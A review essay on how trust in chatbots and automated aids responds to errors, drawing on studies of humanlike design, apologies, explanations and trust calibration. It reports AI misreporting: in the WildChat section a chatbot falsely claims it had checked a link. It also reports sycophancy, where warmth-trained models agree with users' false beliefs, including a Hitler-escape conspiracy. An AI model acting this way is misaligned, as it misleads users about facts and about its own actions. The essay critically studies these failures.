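In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar studied whether a conversational style makes people believe false information. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each submitted one question from a prepared set and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants found the more conversational version more credible, even when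 the information was blatantly wrong.

This is a difference in the level of trust. Participants who believed the answer did not know it was wrong, so the result doesn't show whether they would forgive an error. But it means a conversational chatbot could keep people's trust simply because fewer of them doubt its answers.

Liao and Sundar also tried adding a warning icon, an optional button for checking the answer, or a required one. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it, but they may already have been suspicious, so the required button gives better evidence that checking itself lowers trust.

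### How a humanlike chatbot can make an error seem normal

Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Normality*, studied small errors that users notice. To illustrate their theory, suppose a shop's chatbot gets the colour of a customer's order wrong.

1. If the chatbot has a humanlike design, the customer perceives it as more human.
2. People expect other people to make small mistakes, so the wrong colour does not make the situation seem abnormal.
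3. Because nothing seems out of order, the customer is less likely to look for a cause. Psychologists call this search for a cause attribution.
4. A customer who has not gone looking for something to blame reacts less negatively and stays more satisfied with the service.

The same error would seem odd coming from a plainer chatbot. The customer would wonder what went wrong and might well decide that the program was faulty. Two experiments generally supported the theory.

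The theory fits well with the perfect automation schema, because a machine's errors should surprise people less if the machine reminds them of human fallibility. It also adds a series of steps that de Visser and colleagues' account of forgiveness lacked, and researchers can measure these steps separately from the final reaction.

Experimenters can randomly assign users to a chatbot design, but they can't assign whether a user finds an error normal. Easy-going people may both see errors as normal and be satisfied with almost any service. The evidence for the middle steps is therefore probably weaker than the evidence that humanlike design affects satisfaction.

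The experiments also measured satisfaction rather than calibrated reliance, and the two can conflict. Looking for the cause of an error can help people predict the next one. A customer who excuses a chatbot's wrong opening hours by thinking "everyone makes mistakes" may not realise that it doesn't account for public holidays, and may arrive at a closed shop again because they didn't check the hours themselves. If good calibration depends on predicting an aid's failures, as Carter and colleagues argue, the process that protects satisfaction could make calibration worse, although the experiments did not test this.

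The errors were also minor. People may expect small mistakes from a person, such as a colleague mixing up two colours. A serious error, such as a pharmacist mixing up two doses, would probably seem abnormal whoever made it, so a human manner might then do very little to protect trust.

Brendel and colleagues conclude that humanlike design matters more for chatbots that are likely to make errors, such as those based on large language models, than for reliable ones that follow a script. This is sensible advice for a company that wants satisfied customers, but it may be close to the opposite of what would help users who need to know when to doubt an answer.

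### Why a human manner can also increase frustration

In an experiment with 210 people, Bellger, Brendel and colleagues (2024, *Anger Against the Algorithm?*) found that those who perceived a chatbot as more human thought it more reliable and felt less anger and frustration over its error. Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025, *Can you imagine?*) found that invented information reduced satisfaction less when people perceived the chatbot as more human. The higher reliability ratings in the first study make trust better calibrated only if people would otherwise underestimate the chatbot.

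The studies disagree about why humanness helps. In *Is It Me, or Is It You?*, Hildebrandt, Brendel and Dennis (2024) compared two ways it might work, one cognitive (people explain the error differently) and one affective (it appeals to their desire for social contact). In two experiments with 252 people, humanness affected satisfaction in the affective way. Perhaps these users enjoyed the interaction more, in which case we could infer little from their satisfaction about how they judged the error.

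In *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents*, Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023) studied why about one user in ten swears at chatbots or is otherwise aggressive towards them. In the main experiment, 201 people used a chatbot that made a series of errors. Seeing the chatbot as more humanlike directly increased their frustration, but it also increased their satisfaction with the service, which reduced frustration. It also made them less likely to use highly offensive words.

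The number of errors might explain the conflict with the 2026 result. A single error can seem human, but people who repeatedly get things wrong are exasperating too. The humanlike chatbot may also have raised users' expectations, as de Visser suggested for the expressive Pepper robot. An experiment that varied both the number of errors and the chatbot's design could distinguish between these explanations. Benedikt Brendel is an author of all five papers, so replication by an independent team would also help.

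### Humanlike design and trust when nothing goes wrong

If a humanlike chatbot keeps more trust after an error, it may have started with more. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' second experiment tested whether humanlike design raises trust. It involved 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, bringing the total for both experiments to 3,500.

The researchers independently varied how humanlike and how sociable the chatbot was. The more humanlike version had a name and a picture of a person, wrote informally and varied the speed and length of its replies. The more sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style.

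The version with both features seemed more human than the version with neither, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. It did not seem more competent or intelligent. People sent it more messages, but on average they did not trust it more.

To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers gave each participant 100 points worth money. Participants could send some of them to the chatbot, which received three times that amount and decided how much to return. They sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. This is much stronger evidence of no difference than most null results in this field provide.

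But the game measured whether participants trusted the chatbot to be fair, not whether they trusted its answers, because they knew the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points. Someone might trust a chatbot's medical facts without trusting it to be fair. The researchers also asked participants about trust directly, and found no significant overall increase there either.

Humanlike features raised self-reported trust in Brazil, while people in Japan reported less trust in the version that combined a humanlike design with a factual tone. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people in Japan may be more familiar with humanlike machines, and therefore quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

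These differences are less certain than the overall result. Each version had only about 100 users per country. The researchers also compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. Of these 108 comparisons, about five would be statistically significant by chance even if humanlike design had no effect anywhere. In Japan, even the version with both features did not seem significantly more human than the plainest one, so it is unclear whether humanlikeness caused the loss of trust.

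In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied which features make a chatbot seem human and which make people trust it. They instructed a Google model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, and 58 people, mostly students, talked to all nine combinations. Another 57 people talked to versions that differed in empathy. Participants gave all ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

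Raising the chatbot's warmth from minimal to maximal made it seem 1.3 points more human but raised trust by only 0.6 points. The same change in competence raised trust by 2.3 points, mostly between minimal and medium competence, and had no clear effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Two kinds of empathy, understanding the user's perspective and seeming to share the user's feelings, both made the chatbot seem more human, but only the first raised trust, by about half a point.

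Neither Schimmelpfennig and colleagues nor Kadambi and colleagues planted errors in the conversations, so neither study measured how trust falls after one. The chatbots with minimal competence come closest to a test of this, because some of their answers were presumably poor. If warmth made people more forgiving of poor answers, it should have raised trust most when competence was low. Kadambi and colleagues found no sign of this, since trust depended on competence about equally at every level of warmth. But with 58 people, the comparison between the warmest and coldest versions has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. Participants also compared separate chatbots rather than watching one fail.

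Humanlike wording alone seems to have little effect on trust. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 people in the Netherlands a two-minute video of a first responder asking a chatbot about an emergency. Averaged across conditions, trust was 4.84 out of 7 with humanlike wording and 4.81 with machinelike wording. The margin of error is about 0.2 points, so a large effect is unlikely. But the wording changed how human the chatbot seemed by only about 0.2 points out of 5, and participants watched someone else use the chatbot. The study did not vary whether the chatbot made errors.

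One of its minor results is relevant to the perfect automation schema. Participants who were told nothing about the chatbot's reliability estimated it at about 69%, well below the 93% that the Oklahoma students had expected of the contrast detector. If people generally expect a chatbot to be wrong almost a third of the time, its errors should not surprise them much.

### Mistakes that a person would not make

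A chatbot can sound human and still make mistakes that no person would, such as miscounting the letters in a common word. In the 2006 experiments, errors on easy tasks damaged trust in an automated aid more than errors on hard ones did. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether this also holds for generative AI. Their tool drew diagrams from written instructions, though it was not a chatbot.

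The 577 participants, all adults in the United States, first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents for each diagram it drew correctly. The computer picked a random price, and participants paid that price if they had bid at least as much. This rule makes it best to bid exactly what the chance is worth, so the bids are a measure of reliance.

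People bid less after seeing more errors. They bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, so errors on easy tasks did not clearly reduce reliance on the tool more than errors on hard tasks did.

Easy errors had a slightly worse effect than hard ones on people's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them. Among participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors also bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. This second pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating, but it may mean that people who follow AI have learned to expect odd failures.

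The average bid could also hide a sensible reaction. Someone who sees the tool fail only on simple diagrams can bid little for simple ones and more for complex ones, which would be good calibration but might leave the average unchanged. Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if it is clear enough to learn, and they propose testing patterns that are harder to spot.

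The overall size of the drop looks like ordinary learning. Suppose people initially expect the tool to succeed 90% of the time and weight this expectation as ten trials. Suppose also that they bid only 60% of what a successful tool would be worth to them, because they have to write the instructions themselves and may write them badly.

| Errors in ten diagrams | Expected success rate afterwards | Bid in this model | Actual average bid |
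|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 27 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 80% | 24 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 70% | 21 cents | 21 cents |

These assumptions were chosen to fit the bids, so the perfect match is not strong evidence for the model. The match does show that one can explain the bids without supposing that people gave errors extra weight.

### When training for warmth causes errors

Researchers who run experiments on humanlike design usually try to keep the quality of the answers the same, but outside the laboratory the design can change the answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer. They used 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations, which another model had rewritten in a friendlier and more empathetic style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the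 same.

The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher. (The paper's summary gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.) The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was about 11 points when the user also stated a false belief.

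The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the example of a question about whether Adolf Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model answered that Hitler had died in Berlin. The warm model invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and said that declassified American documents supported the idea that he had escaped.

Several checks suggest that warmth, rather than retraining in general, caused the drop in accuracy. Three of the models were also trained in a cold, direct style, and they stayed about as accurate as before or became more accurate. The warm models' shorter answers explained little of the gap. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining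 it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

All five models date from 2024, and companies may use more careful training methods than the study's. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a chatbot warm reduces its accuracy. They suggest that training on replies that are warm but still disagree honestly, such as those of skilled therapists, might avoid the loss of accuracy.

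Together with Brendel and colleagues' results, this raises the possibility that one design choice both increases errors and makes users react less to them. Suppose a chatbot gets 16 out of 100 answers wrong, and users object to half of these errors. Its developer then makes it warmer, and it gets 24 wrong, but users object to only a third. The company still receives eight complaints, so it sees no change, but the number of errors that users did not object to has doubled from 8 to 16.

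Some parts of this argument have evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues showed that warmth can increase a chatbot's errors, and Kadambi and colleagues showed that warmth makes a chatbot seem more human. Brendel and colleagues showed that seeming human can soften people's reactions to small errors. The untested step is whether people keep relying on a warm chatbot after they have seen the kinds of errors that warmth causes. Ibrahim and colleagues tested only the models' answers, not how users reacted. Brendel and colleagues measured satisfaction after minor errors, which are less serious than bad medical advice.

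Normality may also not be the main issue, because many of the warm models' additional errors came from agreeing with a user's false belief. Users would have no reason to see such an answer as a mistake, so they would have nothing to forgive. Testing this would require giving people either the original or the warm model, letting each make its own errors, and recording how often people follow wrong answers before and after they learn that one was wrong.

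### Complaints in real conversations

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, and the researchers chose the task. Records of ordinary conversations can show what people do when they have their own reasons for asking. Erdal searched WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, for messages in which users said something was wrong and for repeated apologies by the chatbot. This produced 24 conversations in which the user noticed a factual error and pursued it over several messages.

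Some users told the chatbot that its answer contradicted what they knew. Others tested it with questions they could already answer, asked whether it had made something up or deceived them, or complained. One user, who repeatedly asked for a link to a laptop's support page and kept getting the wrong one, called the chatbot both a "robot" and "mister". Erdal concludes that people treat chatbots partly as faulty instruments and partly as partners who owe them an explanation. If so, users may sometimes see an error as both a machine's and a person's.

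A chatbot can also mislead users who do look for the cause of an error. In the same conversation, the chatbot replied that the link might have changed since it last checked, although it had never checked. A user who believed this would blame the website and might not learn that the chatbot invents links.

These 24 conversations can't show how common any reaction is, because the search found people who noticed an error and stayed to argue, and missed those who believed the answer or left without commenting. The conversations also don't show whether the users came back. Erdal cites an interview in which Kim Kardashian, who was studying law, said that ChatGPT was "always wrong" and had made her fail tests, but that she still consulted it often. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates that someone can complain angrily about a chatbot and still rely on it.

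A company that runs a chatbot could get much better evidence by giving a warm version to a random half of its users and a plain version to the rest. It could then use its records to identify wrong answers and compare how many users in each group check the next answer, ask a person instead or stop using the chatbot.

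## When trust should fall after an error, and what apologies and explanations do

People who keep using a chatbot after a wrong answer don't necessarily trust it too much. If it is usually right and they would do worse without it, they should keep using it. Whether trust should hold or drop steeply after an error depends on whether people will do better with the aid or without it.

### The break-even point

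Suppose a baggage screener working alone judges 75% of suitcases correctly. A program that advises the screener is right 90% of the time when it works normally, but only 60% of the time if it has developed a fault. Following the program raises the screener's accuracy by 15 points if it is working normally and lowers it by 15 points if it is faulty. Because the gain and the loss are equal, the screener should keep following the program as long as the chance of a fault is below one half.

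The break-even chance of a fault, above which a person does better alone, is (*h* − *s*)/(*h* − *d*), where *h* is the aid's normal reliability, *d* is its degraded reliability and *s* is the person's own accuracy. If *h* is 90% and *d* is 60%, the break-even chance is one in six for a screener who is right 85% of the time alone and five in six for one who is right 65% of the time. After the same error, an expert may therefore be right to drop the aid and a trainee right to keep it, even if they agree about how likely a fault is.

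Experiments with real aids are roughly consistent with this. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* cites a meta-analysis finding that automation improves performance when its reliability is above about 70% and may harm it below that. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids helped people tell the two kinds of trial apart, but the 60% aid did not.

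The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. Missing a knife is worse than doing a needless search, so a real screener would need separate break-even points for the recommendations "clear" and "search".

### What an error says about the next recommendation

In this example, a faulty program makes errors 40% of the time and a working one 10% of the time. An error is therefore four times as likely from a faulty program, so by Bayes' rule, seeing an error should multiply the odds of a fault by four. How far trust should fall depends on how likely the screener thought a fault was beforehand.

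| Situation | Chance of a fault before the error | Chance after it | Expected reliability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, good record on familiar suitcases | 2% | 8% | 89%, then 88% |
| Shorter record | 10% | 31% | 87%, then 81% |
| Second error in a row | 31% | 64% | 81%, then 71% |
| New kind of suitcase | 40% | 73% | 78%, then 68% |

In the first two rows, the screener should trust the program a little less but keep following it. In the last two, the chance of a fault is above one half, so the screener should stop following it. Someone whose trust always fell by ten points would overreact in the first row, and someone whose trust never changed would keep following a program that was probably faulty.

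People learn less from a single error when they already know the aid's error rate. If the screener were certain that the program was working and that it made one mistake in ten, the next mistake would be no reason to trust it less. People are rarely that certain, but the better they know an aid's normal error rate, the less one error should surprise them.

Repeated errors are stronger evidence of a fault than a single error, but correct answers in between weaken that evidence. Each correct answer multiplies the odds of a fault by two thirds, so it takes three or four to offset one error. Two errors in a row should therefore worry the screener much more than two errors in twenty suitcases.

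Trust should also depend on whether the errors resemble each other. A program that misses two ceramic knives probably can't detect ceramic knives, so the screener should overrule it when a suitcase might contain one and follow it otherwise. A single rating of overall trust can't show this distinction.

When an aid is given a new kind of task, its user has more reason to expect trouble even before any error occurs, because the aid's past record is weaker evidence of how it will perform. If the airport starts using the program to look for liquids, the screener should be more willing to stop using it after an early mistake, at least for liquids.

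A face or a friendly voice changes these figures only if it carries information about errors. The rising voice in Carter and colleagues' periscope experiment carried such information because it marked the doubtful part of the advice. A warm manner might be a slight reason for caution if a developer produced it with the kind of training that made chatbots less accurate. But if two programs make the same mistakes and only one has a face, the same error should lower trust in both equally.

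People have good reason to treat a tired colleague's errors differently from a faulty program's, because tiredness may pass while a software fault remains. This reason does not apply to a program that merely looks like a colleague.

A screener who stops following the program's advice can still look at it and notice if it becomes accurate again, which isn't possible with the program switched off. This is one practical argument against all-or-none belief.

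### How trust moves from trial to trial

The image-recognition experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* measured how people actually adjust their trust. Its 75 participants rated their trust after each of 40 trials with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The table gives the average change in these ratings, which were on a scale from 0 to 100. It omits two combinations that almost never occurred, in which people rejected advice that agreed with their first answer.

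| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

Errors lowered trust about three times as much as correct advice raised it, when the person's own answers were the same. Researchers call this a negativity bias, but some imbalance is necessary for trust in a mostly correct aid to stay level. An aid that is right 80% of the time gives four correct answers for every error, so each error has to lower trust four times as much as a correct answer raises it. At 90% reliability, it has to lower trust nine times as much. By that standard, participants were not especially hard on errors.

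The small adjustments added up, and participants came to trust the more reliable aids more. After the last trial, average trust was 57 for the aid with 70% reliability, 74 for the one with 80%, and 82 for the one with 90%. These differences arose because participants saw more errors from the less reliable aids; they did not make significantly larger adjustments with those aids. A trust rating is not an estimate of reliability, so we can't tell from these figures whether people trusted the aids too little.

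The effect of the final outcome is harder to justify. Trust fell by 5.0 points when wrong advice led people to give up a correct answer, but by only 3.7 when they kept their answer, even though the aid was equally wrong both times. At an airport, screeners would learn less than they should from near misses, because the program would lose less trust when they happened to catch its mistake, though it would be just as likely to miss the next knife.

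The study also found a contrast effect. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when people's first answer had been wrong and by 1.2 when it had been right. This difference is easier to defend, because advice can improve someone's result only when their own answer would have been wrong. The matching effect for errors was weaker. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when people's first answer had been right and by 4.2 when it had been wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant.

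Participants may have minded losing a correct answer more than seeing the aid fail at something they could do themselves. Their trust fell significantly less after wrong advice that they overruled than after wrong advice that made them give up a right answer. It also fell slightly less than after wrong advice on trials where their first answer was also wrong, though the study did not test this difference.

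### Ratings and decisions in a clinical pilot

Participants in the image experiment learned after every trial whether their answer had been right. Distrusting a bad recommendation is harder before anyone has said that it is bad. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tested this with 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI, which was correct in ten cases and deliberately wrong in 11. They accepted or rejected each recommendation, then answered three questions about whether they trusted it, found it transparent and would act on it. They learned whether it was correct only after answering.

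Their ratings did track correctness to some extent, with wrong recommendations scoring about 0.8 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust rose to 5.4 over four correct recommendations, then dropped to 3.6 at the first wrong one. Participants had not yet received any feedback on it, so something about the advice evidently looked odd. Even so, 28 of the 68 clinicians accepted the first wrong recommendation.

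Over the whole experiment, the clinicians accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones, or 13% excluding cases in which time ran out. Overall, 66% of their decisions were right. Their judgement therefore helped, since accepting every recommendation would have been right 48% of the time and rejecting every one 52%.

Being more sceptical across the board would not have improved that score much. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Under its simplest model, clinicians with this ability to tell good advice from bad could have reached about 69% with the best possible threshold for accepting it. To do much better, they would have needed to recognise more of the errors. (If accepting wrong advice harms patients more than rejecting correct advice does, a stricter threshold would still be worthwhile.)

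Exploratory results suggest that clinicians with more than ten years' experience distinguished more sharply between correct and wrong recommendations in their ratings than less experienced clinicians did, and that participants distinguished less sharply in cases they found hard. Those are presumably the cases where they would most want help.

Trust also declined over time in one set of cases but stayed about level in the other, although the AI was wrong in 11 of 21 cases in both. The sets differed in content, the order of correct and wrong advice, and whether there was a time limit, so Choudhury and colleagues can't say which of these mattered. The pilot is also small, and nurses don't normally make all the diagnoses it asked for. It is mainly useful as a warning about measurement, because a hospital that looked only at the ratings would conclude that staff distrusted bad advice and would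 not notice how often they took it.

### What an apology adds

After an error, an aid can apologize, explain what happened, or do both. These messages often raise trust, but this helps only if trust had fallen too far, and people can rarely tell from the message whether it had.

Suppose the screener follows the program's advice on 60% of suitcases, chosen without regard to whether the advice is right, and an apology raises this to 80%. The same apology then raises the screener's accuracy from 84% to 87% if the program is working, and lowers it from 66% to 63% if the program is faulty.

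In *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, a dissertation on human teamwork with AI, Kox (2025) similarly describes some losses of trust as a sensible response to poor performance and says that repair is most relevant when people lose trust in an AI that deserves it. Kox also distinguishes messages that inform, such as explanations, from messages that appeal to feelings, such as "I am sorry".

The first experiment in the dissertation compared expressions of regret with explanations. Sixty-six people, mostly students, played a virtual military mission in which they had to return to base quickly. A four-legged robot advised them, but halfway through the mission the robot failed to warn them of an approaching enemy. It then expressed regret, explained its failure, did both, or did neither. Expressing regret was crucial for restoring trust, and trust recovered more when the robot also explained its failure.

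This is good evidence that an apology can work for a machine, at least in a game, but it does not show that the apology made trust more accurate. The experiment varied what the robot said but not how reliable it was, so it could not test whether people returned to a good robot and stayed away from a bad one. The groups were also small, with 14 to 18 people each.

Other findings that Kox cites make it doubtful that such messages work mainly by informing people. In one study, a robot's apology helped when people next had to decide whether to trust the robot, but not right after the error, though it would have contained the same information at either time. Another study found that a denial repaired trust better than an apology after a breach of integrity, but a false denial can do that as well as a true one.

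The design of the machine may also affect which apology works. In a study by Kim and Song, people responded better when a humanlike agent blamed itself and when a machinelike agent blamed something external. Designers can use this result to phrase apologies, but users need to know the true cause of the error. If the program missed the knife because its software is faulty, blaming the scanner will lead the engineer to check the wrong machine.

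The humanlike repair behaviour in *Almost Human* raises the same problem, since the agents' advice was getting worse at the time.

### Explanations of why an aid errs

An explanation could do better than an apology because it can give people information about future errors, but it doesn't automatically do better. In the third of the 2003 studies by Dzindolet and colleagues, telling students why the aid might err prevented the usual distrust of a reliable aid and raised both trust and reliance. But it raised them "even when the trust was unwarranted".

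This was a benefit when the aid was good, because the group's earlier experiments had found a great deal of disuse. But a user can know why an aid errs without knowing how often or when it does. Someone who learns that the contrast detector can mistake shadows for a person will find each error understandable, whether the detector is wrong on one slide in ten or four in ten. The explanation helps them decide what to do only if they also know how common such errors are, or can recognise the slides on which shadows are likely to cause errors.

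The later experiments in Kox's dissertation used explanations for several purposes. In one, a drone helped search an abandoned building and failed to warn of a hazard. It sometimes stated its certainty as a percentage before the failure, and sometimes apologised afterwards. The percentage is more promising than the apology for calibrating trust because it can differ from one warning to the next. If it is accurate, people can use it to judge which warnings to doubt.

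In another experiment, a robot left the agreed route because a dried-up river had opened a faster one. The experiment varied whether the robot gave status updates and an explanation, and whether the mission reached its goal. The robot had not malfunctioned, but a soldier who didn't know about the river might think it had. An explanation could keep the soldier from mistakenly losing trust in the robot.

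In the last experiment, a partner blamed either a weak sensor or its own choice of the quickest route. The second explanation was useful because a partner that puts speed before a soldier's safety may well do so again, and students lowered their ratings of its benevolence accordingly. But they could not check whether the explanation was true, so a dishonest one would presumably have had the same effect.

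### Recovery without an apology

An aid can also regain trust by being right again. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot's success or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet. The researchers combined each bet and confidence rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

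The first video showed a success, a failure, or a failure that the robot immediately corrected. The table shows how much confidence changed after each uncorrected failure.

| What the robot did | Change in confidence |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze beside the bottle | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 |

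The evidence that the types of failure differ is weak because the overall comparison just missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. Participants still seem to have given the robot some credit for moving an object smoothly, even if it was the wrong one. One wrote of the stapler, "I know it is capable but not sure overall." But 42% of those who saw the thermos video thought the robot had succeeded, so they can hardly have been forgiving an error they hadn't noticed.

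Everyone then watched the robot succeed twice, with no apology or explanation. Afterwards, 95% of all participants bet on it with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. The first failure still had some effect, as the average score was 3.9 among people who had seen a failure without a correction and 4.6 among the others. This fits the view in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* that machines can regain trust by performing well, but blind faith in them does not return after an error.

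Betting on the robot again was reasonable. Under the simple updating model, someone whose starting estimate of 50% carries the weight of two trials would expect the robot to succeed 60% of the time after one failure and two successes, and 80% of the time after three successes. Both figures are above 50%, though the first only modestly. But an average confidence of 3.9 out of 5 looks rather high for a robot that had failed one time in three, so people may have forgotten the failure a little too quickly.

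Later successes still have an advantage over apologies for repairing trust, because a degraded robot can apologise as well as a working one but can't succeed as consistently. If people respond to performance, their trust should therefore recover more when the robot is working properly. The experiment did not test whether people would stop betting on a robot that kept failing, because the robot always succeeded after the first video. A follow-up should show some participants repeated failures, ideally with an apology in half of the cases to test whether it keeps people betting on the robot.

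### Explanations that come with every recommendation

Many AI systems explain each recommendation as they make it, which is meant to help users spot mistakes sooner. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested whether this works in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026). The 218 participants read the CVs of six applicants for an insurance and finance job. For each applicant, an algorithm gave a suitability score as a percentage, and participants then gave their own. Three of the algorithm's scores were accurate and three were 40% too low.

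Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how work experience, education, final grade, office software and English had affected each score. When a score was too low, the chart was wrong in the same direction. For example, it might show English skills as a weakness although the CV said the applicant was fluent. Participants who compared the chart with the CV should therefore have found the error more easily.

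Participants found the low scores less expected than the accurate ones and trusted the algorithm less after seeing them. Their own scores also differed more from the low scores, by 27 points on average compared with 15 for the accurate ones. Statistically, how unexpected a score seemed accounted for all of accuracy's effect on trust, but only part of its effect on participants' own scores. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's score also served as an anchor, so that people stayed too close to it even when they doubted it.

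The explanatory charts did not make wrong scores seem less expected. They had little effect on how closely people followed accurate scores, but people with charts stayed closer to the wrong ones, so the charts made reliance slightly worse. They also made participants feel that they understood the algorithm better, by about half a point out of 5.

The analysis that found this was exploratory, the effect was small, and the experiment tested only one kind of chart and one kind of error. The result is still useful because trust ratings would not have revealed the problem. Participants with charts gave the algorithm's mistakes more weight than those without, but reported about the same trust in it.

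Explanations don't always have this effect. Kox cites research in which insight into an agent's reasoning made people less inclined to follow automation uncritically and improved their performance. The difference may depend on how much work the user has to do to check the explanation. A chart about a job applicant helps only someone who checks each bar against the CV. Many people probably took the existence of a chart as a sign that the algorithm's output was well founded.

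### Design and training

Designers could state an aid's reliability separately for each type of task. Suppose the screening program is right on 95% of ordinary suitcases but only 50% of crowded ones, and that a third of suitcases are crowded. Its overall reliability is 80%. Suppose also that a screener working alone is right on 75% of each kind. If she knows only the program's overall figure, she does best to follow it every time, and gets 80% right. If she knows both figures, she can follow it on ordinary suitcases and use her own judgment on crowded ones, and get 88% right.

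Publishing an accuracy figure may not be enough, and can do harm. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a study in which information about an AI's accuracy led people to rely on it too much. They became worse at detecting cancer and more inclined to answer that it was present. A single impressive percentage may encourage people to stop checking for themselves. Figures for each type of task at least show them where to look harder, but these figures still need to be tested with users.

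Training should cover the aid's errors and their causes, ideally causes that users can recognise in advance. If screeners know that the program often misses blades that lie flat against a laptop, they know which suitcases to check for themselves. A general warning that the program sometimes makes mistakes doesn't help them choose, and it can be used to excuse any error. Trainees should practise on cases where the program is likely to fail and find out afterwards whether they were right to overrule it. They should also review errors that a colleague caught in time, since people seem to learn less from wrong advice when it does no damage.

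After an error, the most useful message would describe what went wrong, whether it is likely to happen again, and in which cases. If the aid can't determine this, the message should make that clear. Expressing regret may make the message more pleasant, but developers who include it should check that it doesn't make people more likely to accept wrong advice later.

Such checks require measuring reliance on correct advice separately from reliance on incorrect advice. A hypothetical company tries two changes to a program that recommends one of two answers. Change A adds a warm apology after errors, and change B adds a warning on doubtful cases. The figures below are invented.

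| | Accept correct advice | Accept wrong advice | Accept advice overall, aid 80% reliable | Right decisions, aid 80% reliable | Right decisions, aid 60% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 50% | 74% | 74% | 68% |
| Change A | 90% | 70% | 86% | 78% | 66% |
| Change B | 80% | 30% | 70% | 78% | 76% |

A company that measured only how often people accept advice would choose change A, and one that measured accuracy while the program was working well would see no difference between the two changes. Change B's advantage appears only in the second column, or later, when the program has degraded and people need to notice.
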